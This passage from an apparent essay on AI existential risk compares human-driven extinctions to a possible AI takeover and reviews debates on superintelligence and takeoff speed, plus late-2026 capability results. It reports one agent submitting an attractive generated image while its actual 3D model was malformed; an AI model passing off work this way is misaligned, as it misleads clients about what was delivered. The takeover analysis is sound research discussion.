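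Some evidence does not fit the simplest version of the human explanation, in which hunters wipe out large animals soon after arriving. People lived in northern Madagascar more than 4,000 years ago, but large-animal populations in the island's wetter regions collapsed only about 1,000 years ago, according to *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar*. In South America, sites where people killed now-extinct animals span about 10,000 years.

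The species argument may not depend much on whether humans alone caused the extinctions. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, notes that two recent statistical analyses reached opposite conclusions about the cause. But he argues that the human role would be decisive even if climate contributed, provided most of the animals would otherwise have survived the warming as they had survived earlier ones. If climate were the whole explanation, the argument would lose its oldest evidence and have to rely on more recent losses, whose cause is much clearer.

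### The weight of wild mammals

Counts of extinct species leave out most of what happened in the last two centuries. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates the combined weight of all the world's mammals. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly the same as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, according to *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), an account by the Weizmann Institute of Science, where most of the research was done. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, about eighteen times as much. The early figures for wild mammals rest on limited data, but no plausible error would reverse the trend.

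The total mass of whales, seals and other marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, a loss of roughly 70%, while only about 2% of marine mammal species went extinct. Counting extinctions alone would therefore miss most of the decline.

### How people caused the losses

Hunting did the most direct damage. People killed mammoths, horses, bears and ground sloths with projectiles, and probably with traps and fire. Many of the largest animals had no other predators as adults, and they bred slowly, so even modest hunting could kill them faster than they reproduced. The hunters meant to kill each animal, but they had no reason to want the species gone, since they lived off it. Where the decline took thousands of years, perhaps no generation noticed it.

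Industrial whalers also depleted the animals they hunted, even though they had better information. They wanted oil and meat, so they would have benefited from having more whales. Governments began to restrict whaling in the 1960s and banned the commercial hunting of great whales in 1986, but whale populations have recovered only partially.

When people clear land for crops and livestock, the wild animals that lived there starve, leave or die in conflicts with farmers. Hunting sometimes wipes out animals before their habitat is lost. Svenning and colleagues describe tropical forests where the trees are still standing but hunters have already removed most of the large animals.

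Mining can do similar harm. The Democratic Republic of Congo has more than 80% of the world's supply of coltan, an ore used in electronics, and deposits lie under much of the habitat of Grauer's gorilla, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *New Study Offers Hope for Critically Endangered Gorillas*. Someone who buys a phone has nothing against gorillas and has probably never thought of the connection.

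People also introduced species to new places. The thylacine (a striped, dog-like marsupial), the Tasmanian devil and a flightless hen all disappeared from mainland Australia at about the time people introduced the dingo, a wild dog. All three survived in Tasmania, which dingoes never reached. Competition from dingoes is one explanation, though the human population was growing at the same time. Introduced predators and diseases cannot explain the worldwide pattern of extinctions, because they would not have killed mainly the largest animals.

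Some of the harm was deliberate. From 1888 to 1909 the Tasmanian government paid a bounty for dead thylacines in order to protect sheep, and the last known thylacine died in a zoo in 1936. Hatred of a species seems to have caused little of the harm compared with appetite, demand for land and inattention.

### Gorillas now

Related animals can fare differently under the same dominant species, as gorillas show. The latest complete counts, from 2015 and 2018, found 1,063 mountain gorillas. There were about 300 in 1990, according to officials quoted in allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026). Preliminary results from a new census show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026). The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list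 of threatened species, moved mountain gorillas from "critically endangered" to "endangered" in 2018.

Their close relative, Grauer's gorilla (also called the eastern lowland gorilla), is still critically endangered. *Hope for critically endangered gorillas in eastern DRC* (2021) raised the estimate of its population from 3,800 to 6,800, but only because researchers had surveyed forests they could not reach before. *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla* (Solarz, 2026) describes a new assessment of both eastern subspecies, which the IUCN published in August 2026. Senckenberg, a German natural history museum, reports that Grauer's gorillas have declined substantially across much of their range in the past two decades, although numbers have held steady in some forests that local communities manage.

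Western gorillas, nearly all of which are western lowland gorillas, are far more numerous. *Comparative genomic analyses provide new insights into evolutionary history and conservation genomics* puts their number at around 360,000. Even so, the IUCN classed them as critically endangered in its 2016 update, which the South China Morning Post covered.

Mountain gorillas have recovered without becoming better at defending themselves. Tourists pay to see them, and nearby communities receive part of the money, which gives people a reason to keep the gorillas alive. But visitors can infect gorillas with human diseases, and the gorilla population in Uganda's Bwindi forest is growing while the forest is not, as ABC News reports in *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026).

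### The Neanderthals

Neanderthals might be the most relevant precedent, because their brains were about as large as ours and they made tools and used fire. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Bostrom also mentions them in his remark about chimpanzees and humanity's off switch.

It is uncertain why Neanderthals disappeared. Modern humans may have outcompeted them for game, perhaps with better tools or wider networks of allies, or may have brought diseases. The climate was also unstable, and Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups that inbreeding and bad luck could have wiped out even without competition. Some Neanderthals joined modern human groups and interbred with them, which is why most people with ancestry from outside Africa carry about 2% Neanderthal DNA. There is little direct evidence that modern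 humans killed Neanderthals in large numbers.

The Neanderthals' extinction is worrying if competition was the main cause, because a fairly small advantage would then have been enough for us to replace a species almost as capable as ours. If the main cause was their small populations, we can learn very little from their extinction about the effects of greater ability.

### The animals that multiplied

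Some species have become far more numerous under human control. Livestock and pets now make up 59% of the total weight of mammals, humans 36% and wild mammals 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Cattle alone outweigh people. There may be about a billion dogs, including strays, and together they weigh as much as all wild land mammals.

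Cattle descend from the aurochs, an extinct wild ox. Domestication made them very numerous, but domesticated animals often live poorly. Breeders have made chickens raised for meat grow so fast that many have trouble walking, and industrial farms usually slaughter them at about six weeks, though chickens can live for years. Dairy farmers commonly take calves from their mothers within a day or so of birth. They send most cows to slaughter by about age six, though a cow can live to nearly twenty.

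Many pets live much better than farmed animals, with regular food, shelter and medical care, and some owners love them as members of the family. Owners still decide where their pets live, whether they breed and often when they die. Butler predicted that machines would treat people as people treat horses and dogs, but people treat those animals better than they treat chickens, which vastly outnumber both.

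A few wild species have also recovered because people became willing to live with them. According to Svenning and colleagues, Europe's wolf population has grown by more than 1,800% since the early 1960s, and its bison and beaver populations by more than 16,000%, all from very low numbers. Some people now want tighter control of the growing populations, and the animals have no influence over the decision.

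### Whether intelligence explains the record

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They say they know of no example apart from humans, and they cite plants as an example of the reverse. In the Late Devonian, over 350 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. They argue that when one species does destroy another, it is by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, and that natural selection often favours cooperation between species (mutualism).

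Intelligence is not the usual cause of extinction, and the human case is not an instance of a general law of nature. But the species argument requires only that enough cognitive ability can give one species power over others, and the human case is some evidence for that. Plants show that a species can do enormous harm without intelligence, but this gives little reason to think an intelligent species would be safe.

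Humans competed with other species, hunted them and changed their environments, and did so on such a scale because they could make weapons, clear forests and pass on what they learned. These causes are therefore part of an explanation based on intelligence, not alternatives to it. Earlier human relatives also hunted large animals but, with some possible exceptions, did not cause widespread extinctions. Those came with modern humans, whose technology and numbers were both growing, so the record supports accumulated ability as a cause but does not show how much was due to numbers alone.

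Humans have also formed mutually beneficial relationships with other species, such as dogs. But these relationships protected animals that people found useful, on terms that people set. Richards and colleagues expect AI to preserve humans because it depends on human industry, but this would protect people only while that dependence lasted.

AI Impacts lists the related objection that elephants are much more intelligent than moths, yet do not obviously dominate moths. Greater intelligence is not enough for dominance, and elephants cannot build up technology over generations and rarely want anything that moths have. Human power is also limited, since people have not got rid of moths or rats, despite trying hard in some places. Small animals that breed quickly have mostly withstood human dominance far better than large animals that breed slowly. Humans are large and breed slowly, but that would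 matter only if the threat from machines worked at all like hunting.

Most of the very largest land mammals went extinct, and about 47% of living mammal species that weigh 10 kilograms or more are now threatened with extinction. Many others survive, some in greater numbers than ever. But nearly all large land animals have lost control over their future. Whether they keep their habitat, and often whether they live at all, depends on what people want. These outcomes all come from the behaviour of one dominant species, so they show what can happen to the less capable side, but we cannot use them to estimate how likely each outcome would be under a different dominant species.

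## Whether machines can exceed human intelligence

What humans did to other animals is a warning about machines only if machines can become more capable than people. For a long time the arguments about whether they can were almost entirely theoretical, but there is now also a good deal of direct evidence.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

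1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war and a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are cases like the decision, where someone could go further but chooses not to.

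One of his reasons for expecting human-level AI is that the brain seems to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts follow laws. If people can simulate any such system closely enough, they will eventually be able to simulate a brain, and the simulation would behave roughly as the brain does. The argument requires only that such a simulation be possible, not that developers build AI this way.

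To get from human-level AI to AI+, developers need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction, the usual way of making a human-level intelligence, is not extendible, because parents cannot easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be extendible either, because making the simulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent than the original brain. But programmers can improve almost any program, and developers can improve a learning algorithm or train a system for longer. Language models fit this description well, since developers have made them more capable largely by using more data, more computing power and better training methods.

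Anyone who rejects this step has to believe that human intelligence happens to be a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what humans can build. Chalmers finds this implausible because it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached such a limit.

The step from AI+ to AI++ is more doubtful. It is a version of Good's argument that machines would design better machines, and it relies on the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown more than a hundredfold (1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107). If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first generation, because the product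 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never rises above about 1.21.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He doubts that they would set in early, because in his view Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. This example is thin evidence, because Turing also had centuries of other people's mathematics to work with, so his ability doesn't explain all of the difference in results. A phrase like "10% more intelligent" also means little without a way to measure intelligence, and Chalmers acknowledges that the argument could succeed on one measure and fail on another.

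### What evolution shows about engineering

Chalmers's other reason for expecting human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) identifies a problem with this reasoning. Every civilisation that considers the question will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however unlikely that was. Suppose intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would see that intelligence had evolved there, as we do on ours, and might wrongly conclude that it is easy to produce. This is an observation selection effect. Some outcomes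 leave nobody to observe them, so those that people do observe are a biased sample.

How much the effect weakens the argument depends on what people should infer from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

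According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from everyone who exists. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% of people are. Finding yourself in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. Before you learned your room number, this made tails 100 times as likely as heads. The two factors cancel, so you should think heads and tails equally likely.

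The self-indication assumption strongly supports the evolutionary argument. There would be vastly more observers like us if intelligence evolved easily, so under this assumption we should be almost certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. With the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence is not evidence that intelligence evolves easily, so we have to look at parts of the evolutionary record that the selection effect did not guarantee.

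Other clever animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they won't necessarily find that other lineages did. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently of our own ancestors. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, independently evolved similar abilities. So evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system probably does not take extraordinary luck. But nervous systems evolved only once, and no other living species has reached the human level, though this may be because the first species to reach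 it prevents others from following.

The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many very improbable steps human intelligence required. If it required *n* such steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ, so on most of the rare planets where intelligence evolves, it does so near the end of the habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. With seven steps, intelligence would evolve this early on only about a fifth of those planets, because (4.5/5.6)⁷ is about 0.2. With hundreds of steps, it would evolve this early on almost none of them. On this model, probably no more than one of the steps happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

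Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument without defeating it. They are more pessimistic about repeating evolution in simulation. Simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could leave out much of the process, since natural selection also acts on traits irrelevant to intelligence, such as immune systems, but nobody knew whether this would reduce the work by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

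Developers have since made rapid progress without repeating evolution, because language models can start from human writing. The selection effect does not apply to this progress. We would exist whether or not anyone could build a machine that does advanced mathematics, so the existence of such a machine is evidence that the problem was not hopelessly hard.

### Brains and computers

Some limits on human thought come from biology. For example, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the body has to supply the brain with energy. Computers have different limits, and most are much looser. The table's figures for speed and human working memory come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the rest are rough.

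| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of basic parts | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Speed of signals | Up to about 120 metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second, the speed of light |
| Size | About 1.4 litres | A data centre, or several |
| Working memory | Four or five items | Hundreds of thousands of words, for some language models |
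| Copying | About 20 years to raise and educate another adult | An exact copy within minutes or hours |
| Editing | Learning, drugs or surgery | Direct changes to any stored number |

Signal speed affects how large a mind can be. Light travels about 250 kilometres in the time a fast nerve signal takes to cross ten centimetres of brain. A brain the size of a building would coordinate its parts very slowly, but a computer of that size would not.

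Billions of neurons work at once, and one processor cycle accomplishes very little, so these figures do not show that computers think ten million times as fast as people. Speed also differs from intelligence, which is why Chalmers treats them separately. A person who thought a thousand times faster would make the same mistakes, but could do a thousand years of work in one.

Copying and editing may matter more. In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman says that people can copy software, run it faster on faster hardware and easily edit it. Trained models are harder to edit, however, because engineers can change any number in a model but often do not know what that number does. They mostly rely on further training instead.

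Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to write about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that people also misjudge how close a machine is to the top of the human range. In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, he observed that we usually picture intelligence as a line with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a line that starts with a mouse, passes a chimpanzee and continues well beyond humans, those two people would be almost at the same point. Their brains have the same parts, and both can talk, plan and learn from others. A machine that has progressed from mouse to village idiot might therefore need only a little more improvement to pass Einstein.

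This is a useful correction to the idea that genius is close to the limit of what is possible, but it is less reliable as a prediction about particular skills. Programs could beat complete beginners at the board game Go in 1968, but none beat a world-class professional in a match until one defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. The range of human ability at Go was therefore wide, measured by the effort needed to develop programs that could cross it. The range may be much narrower for tasks that every healthy adult manages, such as following a conversation.

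### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Yudkowsky's line and Chalmers's comparison with a mouse both assume that we can rank minds from less to more intelligent. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, rejects this assumption in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argues that intelligence is many separate abilities, so the idea of "smarter than humans" is meaningless. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also expects trade-offs, because engineers cannot make one system the best at everything.

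He is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but squirrels are an awkward example for his argument. They remember where acorns are better than humans do, yet humans control what happens to the forest. Humans came to dominate other species without surpassing them at everything, and machines would not have to surpass humans at everything either. Trade-offs are also most severe when resources are fixed, and a brain limited to about 20 watts must economise in ways that a data centre need not.

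Chalmers anticipated the objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument requires an ability, perhaps programming, that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are better at building systems with still more. Improving this ability must also improve others, such as the ability to do science or make weapons. If programming improves without limit and scientific ability is closely connected to it, scientific ability will improve enormously too.

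This version shows that the argument depends on different mental abilities going together. They tend to do so in people, where someone good at one kind of test is usually above average at others. Chalmers concedes that the same need not be true of machines. Kelly's objection therefore does not rule out machines that surpass us, but it does mean that we cannot infer from a machine's skill at one task that it will be good at another.

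### Whether minds are beyond machines

Other critics doubt that any machine could do what a human mind does. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and he showed how to construct such a statement for each system. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, and that human thought therefore cannot consist of following such rules.

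The usual reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the system is consistent. Nobody could know that about a set of rules as complicated as a brain's, and mathematicians make mistakes, so their own reasoning may not be consistent. Chalmers replies more simply that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical system, even though he thinks it relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. If Penrose is right, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses the same processes.

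John Searle objected that a computer running a program would not understand anything. He compared it to a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person gives perfect answers without understanding them. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since systems with apparently superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they had minds.

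In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues accept that human-like AI might be possible in principle but offer a proof that developers cannot build it by training on data. They analyse the task of using examples of human behaviour to find a program that reproduces such behaviour at least somewhat better than chance. They show that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish it.

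The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. Learning arbitrary patterns is intractable, but human behaviour has a particular structure, as do the networks that learn from it. Learning human behaviour may therefore still be manageable. A machine could also surpass people at science or strategy without reproducing their behaviour.

### What AI can do in December 2026

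In six papers dated 4 December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the most important open problems in topology, the study of shapes and spaces. The conjecture held that any space with the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere must also match it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted the central theorem.

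OpenAI gave two proofs. The one in Lean uses "monopoles", a tool that topology borrowed from physics. The other uses "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison developed with two colleagues (Morrison, *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). AI therefore used ideas from human mathematicians to solve a problem that they had been unable to solve. People usually make progress this way too. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) that its new model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

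*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and some had taken over 100. The agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. Its score is the share of projects on which they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

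In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the submissions were of poor quality and 36% had missing parts. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. By July 2026 the best published score had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, and no higher score has appeared since. Better models account for much of the rise, but the agents also had better tools. In the July tests they could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised each piece of work before submission.

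The score of 41.3% compares Fable 5.2 with specialists, so it does not mean that the model has 41% of a person's ability. The projects come from 23 categories of work, and each professional specialized in one of them. Few people could match an architect, an animator and a sound engineer at their own jobs, so an average person would probably score far lower than the model. By that standard, Fable 5.2 is already past what Chalmers called AI in many fields, and OpenAI's model is past what he called AI+ in at least part of mathematics. But Fable 5.2 fails to match the professionals on most projects.

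The failures are hard to predict from how long a job takes people. The Center for AI Safety found in July that success rates did not fall as the human completion time rose. AI models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly. They were also poor judges of such work. When an AI agent replaced the human evaluators, it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from people. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, although its actual 3D model was malformed.

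Machines had been better at mathematics than at this kind of work for a while, but the gap may be closing. Fable 5.1, the previous version, scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, so the score more than doubled in a single update. When machines are improving this quickly at what they do worst, their uneven abilities are a weak reason to think they will stay behind people in general. The unevenness is a better reason to expect that they will pass us at different times in different fields, with no clear moment at which they become "more intelligent than humans".

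The mathematical results are strong evidence against the idea that human ability is a ceiling for machines, and they undermine the practical side of Penrose's objection. Gödel's theorem still applies to any program that follows formal rules, but such programs have done research that human mathematicians could not finish. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof may hold for the task they defined, but developers have still trained systems that do a large share of skilled remote work. Searle's objection is unaffected, because it concerns what goes on inside a machine and all of this evidence comes from tests of behaviour.

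Kelly's point about separate abilities also holds in the weaker form that strength in one field does not guarantee strength in another. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves dealing with clients or working in a team, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with a perfect score might still be worse than people at such work. Humans came to dominate other species in large part by cooperating, so a perfect score would not show whether machines had overtaken us at one of the abilities that mattered most.

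## What human evolution suggests about sudden progress

Machines already outperform people in some fields, but it is unclear how suddenly they will do so in the rest. The closest precedent is the evolution of humans from apes. Some researchers think this change was abrupt and that AI could make a similar leap. Others think the leap came from peculiarities of evolution that AI development does not share.

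The dispute is about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or to transforming the world. A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. It is discontinuous only if AI jumps far above the level people would have expected from past trends. The distinction matters for safety because smooth progress would give people weaker systems to study before they had to deal with dangerous ones.

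### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky bases his case for a jump on the similarity between humans and chimpanzees. Their ancestors separated only several million years ago, which left time for a limited number of genetic changes, and their brains have the same main parts. Yet humans have built nuclear power stations and travelled to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing even a tenth as impressive. He infers that a small change in the design of a mind can cause an enormous change in what it achieves.

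Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives a version of the argument based on neurons. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer primate, while the second produced a species that took over the world. Developers made a comparable increase when they gave the language model GPT-3 about a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-2. Several such increases might have ordinary results before one has extraordinary results.

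Yudkowsky also stresses how broad the human gain was. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the same brains later proved good enough for nuclear physics. If one set of abilities covers so many fields, an AI that acquired it might improve in all of them at about the same time.

Whether the rise of humans counts as abrupt depends on the timescale. Astral Codex Ten compares the 500 million years since complex animals spread with the history of AI since the 1950s. On that scale, the seven million years between apes and modern humans correspond to about one year of AI research. If the comparison starts with the first apes, around 25 million years ago, those seven million years correspond to about twenty. There were also intermediate stages. *Homo erectus* spread across much of Africa and Asia without mathematics or cities, and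 stone tools became more complex over more than a million years. The rise of humans was very fast by evolutionary standards, but nobody living through it would have noticed a jump.

### What evolution selected for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, accepts that the comparison with chimpanzees is awkward for people who expect smooth progress. He answered it in 2018 with what Ngo later named the changing selection pressures argument, according to Issawiki's *Changing selection pressures argument*. It has four steps:

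1. Natural selection favours whatever helps an individual leave offspring. For chimpanzees, this had little to do with technology, science or building up culture.
2. Simple changes could therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things, because selection had never worked on them directly.
3. Once such abilities began to help individuals reproduce, selection improved them, and the easy gains came quickly.
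4. Developers select AI systems for usefulness all along. If a simple change makes AI much more useful, they will probably adopt it while AI is still fairly weak, so easy gains will not pile up.

Christiano adds that intelligence helps groups of humans far more than it helps each member. Someone who passes on knowledge to the next generation may gain almost nothing personally, so selection for this behavior is weak even when the whole group would benefit.

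Astral Codex Ten compares the situation to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. This can happen only if the company has spent years ignoring an obvious way to make money, which AI companies are unlikely to do.

Yudkowsky grants that developers aim for general ability in a way that evolution did not, so AI's path should look somewhat different. But he thinks Christiano is too quick to conclude that the path will be smooth. Humans exist, so there is at least one place in the space of possible minds where a small addition brings competence in many fields at once. Evolution reached that place without selecting for such broad competence, and developers might reach it too.

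Such a place exists, but that does not show how big the last step towards it would be for AI. Chimpanzees survived well in forests but could not do engineering, so the step to humans was huge when measured by engineering. An AI that already programs, writes and does mathematics has a much smaller step to take. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a large gap that partial progress does not fill, and one example from biology is weak evidence for such a gap.

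### Whether developers could miss a simple improvement

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo argues that AI developers, like evolution, may fail to pursue simple but powerful changes. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and only a 30% chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Christiano's argument seems to need both claims to be true, and the chance of that would be 15% if they were independent.

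Ngo nevertheless became only slightly more confident in a very fast takeoff. His post criticises a rebuttal of one argument that AI will improve itself very quickly, and he thinks each further layer of argument leaves out more of what matters.

The answer to his first question depends on why apes lack advanced culture, by which he means skills such as language, imitation and teaching. He considers three explanations and very roughly estimates how likely each is to be the most important.

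| Why apes lack advanced culture | Ngo's weight | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may jump once AI has the other skills |
| It would be useful, but selection does not directly favour it | 45% | Progress may be smooth, because developers select for usefulness |
| It is too complex to evolve before other skills do | 15% | Developers may add important skills quickly once others are in place |

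Part of the case for the first explanation is that skills last much longer if they are copied with slightly fewer errors. Larger social groups might also have made culture more valuable.

Selection might fail to favour culture because culture requires at least two individuals. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. Ngo doubts that this problem was impossible to overcome, because chimpanzees help one another and cooperation often begins among relatives. He still gives this explanation the most weight, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees a useful culture.

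The explanation from complexity is the hardest to assess. Human infants learn language with remarkable skill, and it is unclear how much of that skill depends on mental abilities that evolved earlier.

On his second question, Ngo points out that AI researchers have neglected good ideas before. Many lost interest in neural networks, the basis of today's AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it would help apes.

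A neglected idea can cause a larger jump in AI progress if computing power grows before researchers find it. If an insight makes a given amount of computing power ten times as effective, researchers who find it early will apply it to small machines and improve AI modestly, but those who find it twenty years later can apply it at once to vastly larger machines. Ngo thinks this pattern has become more likely, because new ideas in AI now mostly help researchers exploit computing power, whereas they used to partly substitute for it.

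Developers may also fail to select for the right thing. They often train AI on whatever they can measure easily and hope the resulting skills carry over to other work. They understand little of what training does inside a network, so they can more easily overlook an important improvement.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under Ngo's post that Christiano's argument requires only that developers select for something different from what evolution selected for, not that they search better than evolution did. Shah compared this to a physicist who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast because of years of related mathematics. The physicist's ability in algebra jumps, but the earlier lack of it was not an oversight, because the physicist had been trying to learn physics. Shah would expect smooth progress even if developers searched as clumsily as evolution, so long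 as they kept judging AI by its usefulness.

Shah also found it strange to expect more jumps from less competent researchers, since deep understanding can produce a jump, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo answered that researchers can be clever enough to make a breakthrough and still spend years looking in the wrong place.

Shah is right about what Christiano's argument requires, but Ngo's worry about measurement remains. If developers select for test scores that differ from real usefulness, they too are selecting for the wrong thing. Commercial pressure limits how long this can last, because customers notice when a high-scoring system doesn't help them. People can also make up for what an AI lacks, so a program that does half of a job is already worth paying for, whereas an animal has to do everything well enough to survive. The program's value can therefore grow gradually even while it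 lacks an important ability.

### Knowledge that survives its owner

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in an AI's abilities that safety methods can't keep up with. The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work.

According to Pope, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only slow genetic changes carry over. Human culture changed this by letting each generation keep part of what the last one had learned. Progress could therefore speed up enormously without human brains suddenly becoming better at learning.

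Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The estimate assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes roughly 1.2 billion adjustments in the time that evolution makes one. It also assumes that only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture. These inputs are guesses, and treating one adjustment in a brain as equal to one generation of selection is a large simplification. But even if the inputs were wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would still advance much faster than genes.

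Pope argues that AI training does not have this bottleneck. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, rather than training millions of small networks for a lifetime each and then deleting what they learned. They train each new model largely from scratch, but with several times as much computing power as the last. Even perfect reuse of the old work would therefore speed things up only modestly, and developers have no untapped reserve a billion times larger than what they already use.

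Pope allows that a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems took over AI research, or if they gathered their own training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture and easier to study in advance.

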